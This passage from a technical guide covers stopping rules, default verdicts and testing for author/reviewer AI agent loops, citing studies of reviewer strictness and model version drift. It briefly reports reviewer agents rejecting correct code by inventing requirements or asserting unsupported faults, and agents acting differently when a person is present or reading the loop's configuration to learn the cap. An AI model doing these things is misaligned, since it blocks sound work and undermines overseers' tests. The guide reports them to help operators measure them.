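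If a defect is 20 times as bad as a needless hold, holding is the better default in seven of the nine cells, including all six for coding. An operator can reasonably choose it without measuring anything. If a defect is only twice as bad, accepting is better in six cells and holding in three, so the right default depends on the agents' actual rates.

### When rounds are not independent

The table stops at one round because the formula treats each round as a new chance to settle the dispute, but agents often repeat themselves. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 unchanged patches a second time, and it never changed its verdict. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of change could still be as high as 16%, but a repeated verdict on unchanged code is weak evidence. With the invented rates and *L* = 20, applying the formula literally would make the loop accept the invoice feature after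 six rounds, merely because the reviewer had repeated its objection.

Suppose instead that the agents can't settle a fifth of the valid objections and a fifth of the invalid ones, because neither agent can check the deciding fact. The rest follow the earlier rates, *v* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.7. After three rounds, *p* is 35% instead of 16%, just enough to make holding the better default even at *L* = 2. After ten rounds, *p* is back up to 47%, close to its starting value, because nearly all the objections still open are ones the agents can't settle.

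It is safer to estimate *p* directly. If somebody has established the truth in fifty disputes that reached the cap, the share in which the objection was valid gives an estimate of *p* without *v*, *w* or any assumption about independence. This estimate still applies only to disputes between the same agents with the same cap.

### When the losses are hard to price

Nobody knows exactly what a leak of invoices would cost, but the operator can choose a default without an exact figure. The two defaults cost the same when *L*/*D*, the cost of a bad merge divided by the cost of a needless hold, equals (1 − *p*)/*p*. At *p* = 16%, that ratio is about 5, so the operator only has to judge whether a bad merge would cost more than five times as much as a needless hold. At 48% the ratio is about 1, and at 5.4% it is about 17.

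The two losses should cover everything that differs between holding and accepting. If a later test would probably catch the defect, *L* is smaller. If the change repairs a fault that customers already face, *D* can be the larger loss. With *D* = 20 and *L* = 2, which are also invented values, the loop should hold the repair only if the objection is more than 91% likely to be valid.

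## Testing the stopping rules before and after use

The less harmful default depends on *p*, the chance that an objection still open when the loop ends is valid. An operator can measure *p* by running the loop on disputes whose right outcome is known. The same runs show how often each stopping rule leads to shipping a defect or holding back sound work.

### Building a set of disputes

A reasonable first test set is 100 disputes, half with a valid objection and half with an invalid one. Each dispute needs the code, the reviewer's first finding and a check that shows which side is right. The valid half measures how often the loop lets a defect through, and the invalid half measures how often it delays or damages correct work.

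An arbiter that upholds most invalid comments can still look accurate if the test set contains too few of them. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models whether individual code-review comments were technically correct. GLM-5.3, the best general-purpose model they tested, upheld 98.7% of the correct comments but caught only 20.8% of the incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy was still 70.5%, compared with about 64% for upholding every comment.

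Valid objections are easy to collect. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) provides 184 pull requests with 234 tests that fail on the original code and pass once the author has dealt with the objection. A team's own closed disputes are safer to test on, because models may remember public ones. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 conference papers with published decisions, and the model recognised 28.

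Invalid objections are harder to find. Pan and colleagues' experts found only 65 among 829 human comments, so the team made 370 more from correct comments by reversing a statement, changing a function name or attaching the comment to the wrong code. Reviewer agents tend to make different mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that reject correct code because they invent requirements, exaggerate rare cases or assert faults without support. The invalid half of the test set should include some objections of these kinds.

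*RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviewers of hardware designs, found that testing with artificial bugs hid how often reviewers miss real ones. It recommends measuring both missed bugs and false alarms on matched items. For the invoice feature, the matched items could be the draft without the ownership check, where the objection "any customer can open any invoice" is valid, and the same draft with the check added, where it is invalid.

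### Running once and replaying the rules

The operator runs each dispute to a high limit, such as ten rounds, with stall detection and escalation switched off. After every round, the program saves the code, the findings record, the tokens and the time. It can then calculate where each set of rules would have stopped. Three caps, a stall signal that is on or off, three arbiters (none, a third model or a person) and two defaults make 36 combinations. Testing them all on 100 disputes would take 3,600 separate runs, but replaying the saved rounds takes only 100, plus the arbiters' rulings. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* used this method, with the same function deciding when to stop in both the live loop and the replay.

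Replay is valid only for rules that end the run. If a rule removes one stuck finding and lets the agents continue with the others, or if the arbiter sends the work back, the later rounds would have gone differently, so the operator has to run those cases again from the saved state.

The best score among 36 combinations on 100 disputes is partly luck, so it is better to choose the rules on half of the disputes and measure them on the other half. Even if the loop accepts no defects in a sample of only 50 valid disputes, the true rate of accepted defects could still be about 6%.

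### What to report

Suppose a loop has a cap of three rounds, a standoff counter and a human arbiter. Of 100 test disputes, 68 converge, the standoff counter ends 20, the cap ends 10 and errors end 2. The 32 undecided disputes go to the arbiter, who rules correctly on 20 and never answers the other 12. In three of those 12, the objection is valid. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

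| Invented example, 100 disputes | Accept by default | Hold by default |
|---|---|---|
| Converged | 68 | 68 |
| Converged on a wrong result | 12 | 12 |
| Settled by a person | 20 | 20 |
| Left to the default | 12 | 12 |
| Defects accepted by default | 3 | 0 |
| Sound changes held by default | 0 | 9 |
| Loss from the default, if a defect costs 20 and a needless hold 1 | 60 | 9 |
| Loss from the default, if a defect costs 2 and a needless hold 1 | 6 | 9 |

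Here *p* is 3 in 12, or 25%, so holding is better if a defect does more than three times as much harm as a needless hold. The 25% comes from a test set built so that half the objections are valid. If only a fifth of the reviewer's objections are valid in real use, each valid test dispute stands for 0.4 real ones and each invalid one for 1.6. Per 100 real disputes, accepting would then let in 1.2 defects, and holding would keep out 14.4 sound changes. The break-even ratio would rise from 3 to 12.

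The 12 wrong results among the converged runs occurred because the reviewer dropped a valid objection or the author broke sound work. The number of disputes left to the default was also 12, and an operator who checks only the undecided runs would miss the wrong results in the converged ones.

Token use is best reported per settled finding, counting the tokens from all runs. If the 100 runs used 15.4 million tokens and settled 88 findings, that is 175,000 tokens per finding. Counting only the converged runs might give 140,000, because it omits tokens used in disputes that settled nothing. Time should be reported the same way, with time spent waiting for a person listed separately from computing time.

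In Lin, Wang and colleagues' *BAGEN* (2026), agents estimated their remaining budget and raised an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Stopping early saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs. An operator should weigh that kind of saving against the number of runs the rule would have ended just before they succeeded.

After launch, teams need to track how many requests go to people, what share go unanswered and how long answers usually take, because people's habits change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%, though better code could explain some of the increase. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. If waits keep growing, a deadline based on the first month's response times could leave more and more disputes to be settled by the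 default.

### Logging why each run stopped

Without separate exit reasons, the log in this example would show 100 finished runs, but not that 32 of them, like Contrast Security's failed run, had not converged. The operator couldn't calculate *p* or even notice that it needed calculating.

podcast-pipeline's *MVP-1 creator/reviewer loop* has a better design. One agent writes titles and other text for a podcast, and another reviews them. The loop converges only if the reviewer's verdict is "ok" and the writer also declares the work done. If it reaches its maximum number of rounds first, the outcome is "needs_human" and the reason is "iteration_limit". The program saves every round and locks the outcome and reason, so a later run can't overwrite them.

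If the reviewer asks for a person in the first round, the program records the request but keeps going, so a run that was stuck from the start can end with the same logged reason as one that was still improving. *12 Angry AI Agents*, a 2026 simulation of a jury, records separate reasons for these two cases. The agents vote every twelve turns, and if three votes in a row bring no change, the simulation records a hung jury. A run can also end by reaching the limit of 150 turns, but none came near it.

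Even when a system records separate exit reasons, a program can misread why a run ended by checking the wrong field. Anthropic's *stop reasons* documentation lists different result types for success, the turn limit, the budget limit and an execution error. Each result also includes the stop reason of the model's last message, which Anthropic notes can be "end_turn" in a run that hit its turn limit. A model normally returns that value when it has finished its response, so a log based on this field would count some capped runs as complete.

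The code that reads the verdict can also contain a hidden default. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) had to infer accept or reject from the tone of reviews that gave no explicit decision, and its program treated unclear cases as rejections. For one reviewing system, most ways of reading the reviews gave an acceptance rate of 4% or less on papers that people had accepted, but one rater's readings gave 42%. A review loop should treat an unreadable verdict as an error and save the original text.

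### What saved runs cannot show

Replay assumes that the agents would have written the same messages under every rule, which may be false if they know the rule. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of agents chose each turn whether to attack or do nothing. An attack ended the game, and every game had a maximum of ten turns. 65% of 80 games ended in an attack when agents didn't know how long the game would last, and all games did when agents knew it would last exactly ten turns. Only the agents' information had changed, so replaying the first set of games would have mispredicted how often the second set ended in an attack.

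The game rewarded attacking first, which a review loop does not necessarily do. Deadlines can also encourage agreement. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer under a time limit. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time, and in 32% when each message also showed the time left. When the limit was five to nine turns instead, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations.

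The effect varied by model. Showing the time left raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 44.7% to 72.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal either way. Telling agents to keep track of the time themselves helped GPT-5.1 a lot and slightly hurt GPT-5-mini. More agreement isn't necessarily better in a review, because a countdown could make the author accept an invalid objection, which would end the loop sooner but with worse code.

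Keeping the cap secret doesn't make the agents neutral. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that didn't know the number of rounds acted as if they were switching at random between short-term and long-term play, and the pattern varied widely between models. An agent may also find the cap if it can open the loop's configuration file.

There seems to be no published experiment in which agents are told who wins a tie. The nearest evidence is in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), where a model reviewed papers after being told to assume that most are mediocre or flawed unless they clearly show otherwise. It gave about 73% of them a 6, whereas under milder instructions it gave most papers an 8. The model was also told to be extremely critical, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the burden of proof alone.

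An operator can test whether knowing the stopping rules changes how the agents argue by running the same disputes live in four versions. The agents know nothing about the rules in the first, only the cap in the second, the cap and an accept default in the third, and the cap and a hold default in the fourth. If the author fixes fewer valid objections in the third version than in the second, or the reviewer withdraws fewer invalid ones in the fourth than in the second, the default is affecting how the agents argue as well as how disputes end.

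Agents may also behave differently when a person is present. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents negotiated differently with a user present, even a passive one. The users were simulated, but the finding is still a reason to include some live escalations in the test.

### Retesting after a model change

The developer's approval rate fell by about half after a switch from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and the drop was probably not due to chance. When Guo had several Claude versions review the same two dozen papers with the same prompt, Opus 4.8 rated 54% of them acceptable and Opus 5 rated 17%.

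On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. The verdict worsened on 95 papers and improved on none. The drop was similar with Google's models on 60 papers, from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Running the same version twice on those 60 papers changed at most five verdicts, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

Even when Guo told the models to put roughly the top 30% of papers on the accept side, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The two versions still ranked papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but they used very different thresholds for acceptance.

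No published study seems to have measured how a new reviewer version changes the number of rounds, but Guo's results suggest that it could increase it. After Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. With twice as many mostly well-founded weaknesses, the author has more to settle, and the loop takes even longer if the reviewer also blocks more sound work.

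A new model version can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Qwen 3.6 scored research proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 and changed 33% of the accept decisions. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, which made it useless as a judge of proposals. On 48 short programs, half with a planted bug, it could still tell good programs from bad ones, though it scored them more generously than its predecessor did. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes shifted how severely models marked essays, in no consistent direction. A team therefore has to retest each new version on its own kind of work.

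Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on a small set of items of known quality, using about 200 model calls, and asking three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can it still tell sound work from flawed? | More than half of its scores are identical, or the gap between sound and flawed items is below 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use it |
| Does it rank items as the old version did? | The two versions agree less with each other than each does with itself | Score everything again, or keep the old version |
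| Is its cut-off in the same place? | More than 10% of accept decisions change | Adjust the threshold |

About 24 items were usually enough for a working judge, but a small set can understate the change. For GPT-5.5, 12.5% of accept decisions changed on the small set, compared with 33% on 220 other proposals. If a reviewer only approves or blocks, it has no score to adjust, so the operator should rerun the disputes, replay the rules and choose the cap and default again.

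A test of a new reviewer should start from the first round. If it continues an old reviewer's saved run, the new reviewer may behave partly like the old one. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a model given another model's history shifted towards that model's way of reasoning.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests whenever the model version or the prompts change. A review loop should also run these tests on a schedule, because a hosted model can change without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next.

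The fixed disputes also help to explain a sudden change in live results. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a set of human-labelled items that the judge rescores at intervals. The items never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. If escalations double in a week and the reviewer's verdicts on the fixed disputes have changed, the reviewer has probably changed. If those verdicts are the same, the operator should look at the author agent or the incoming work.
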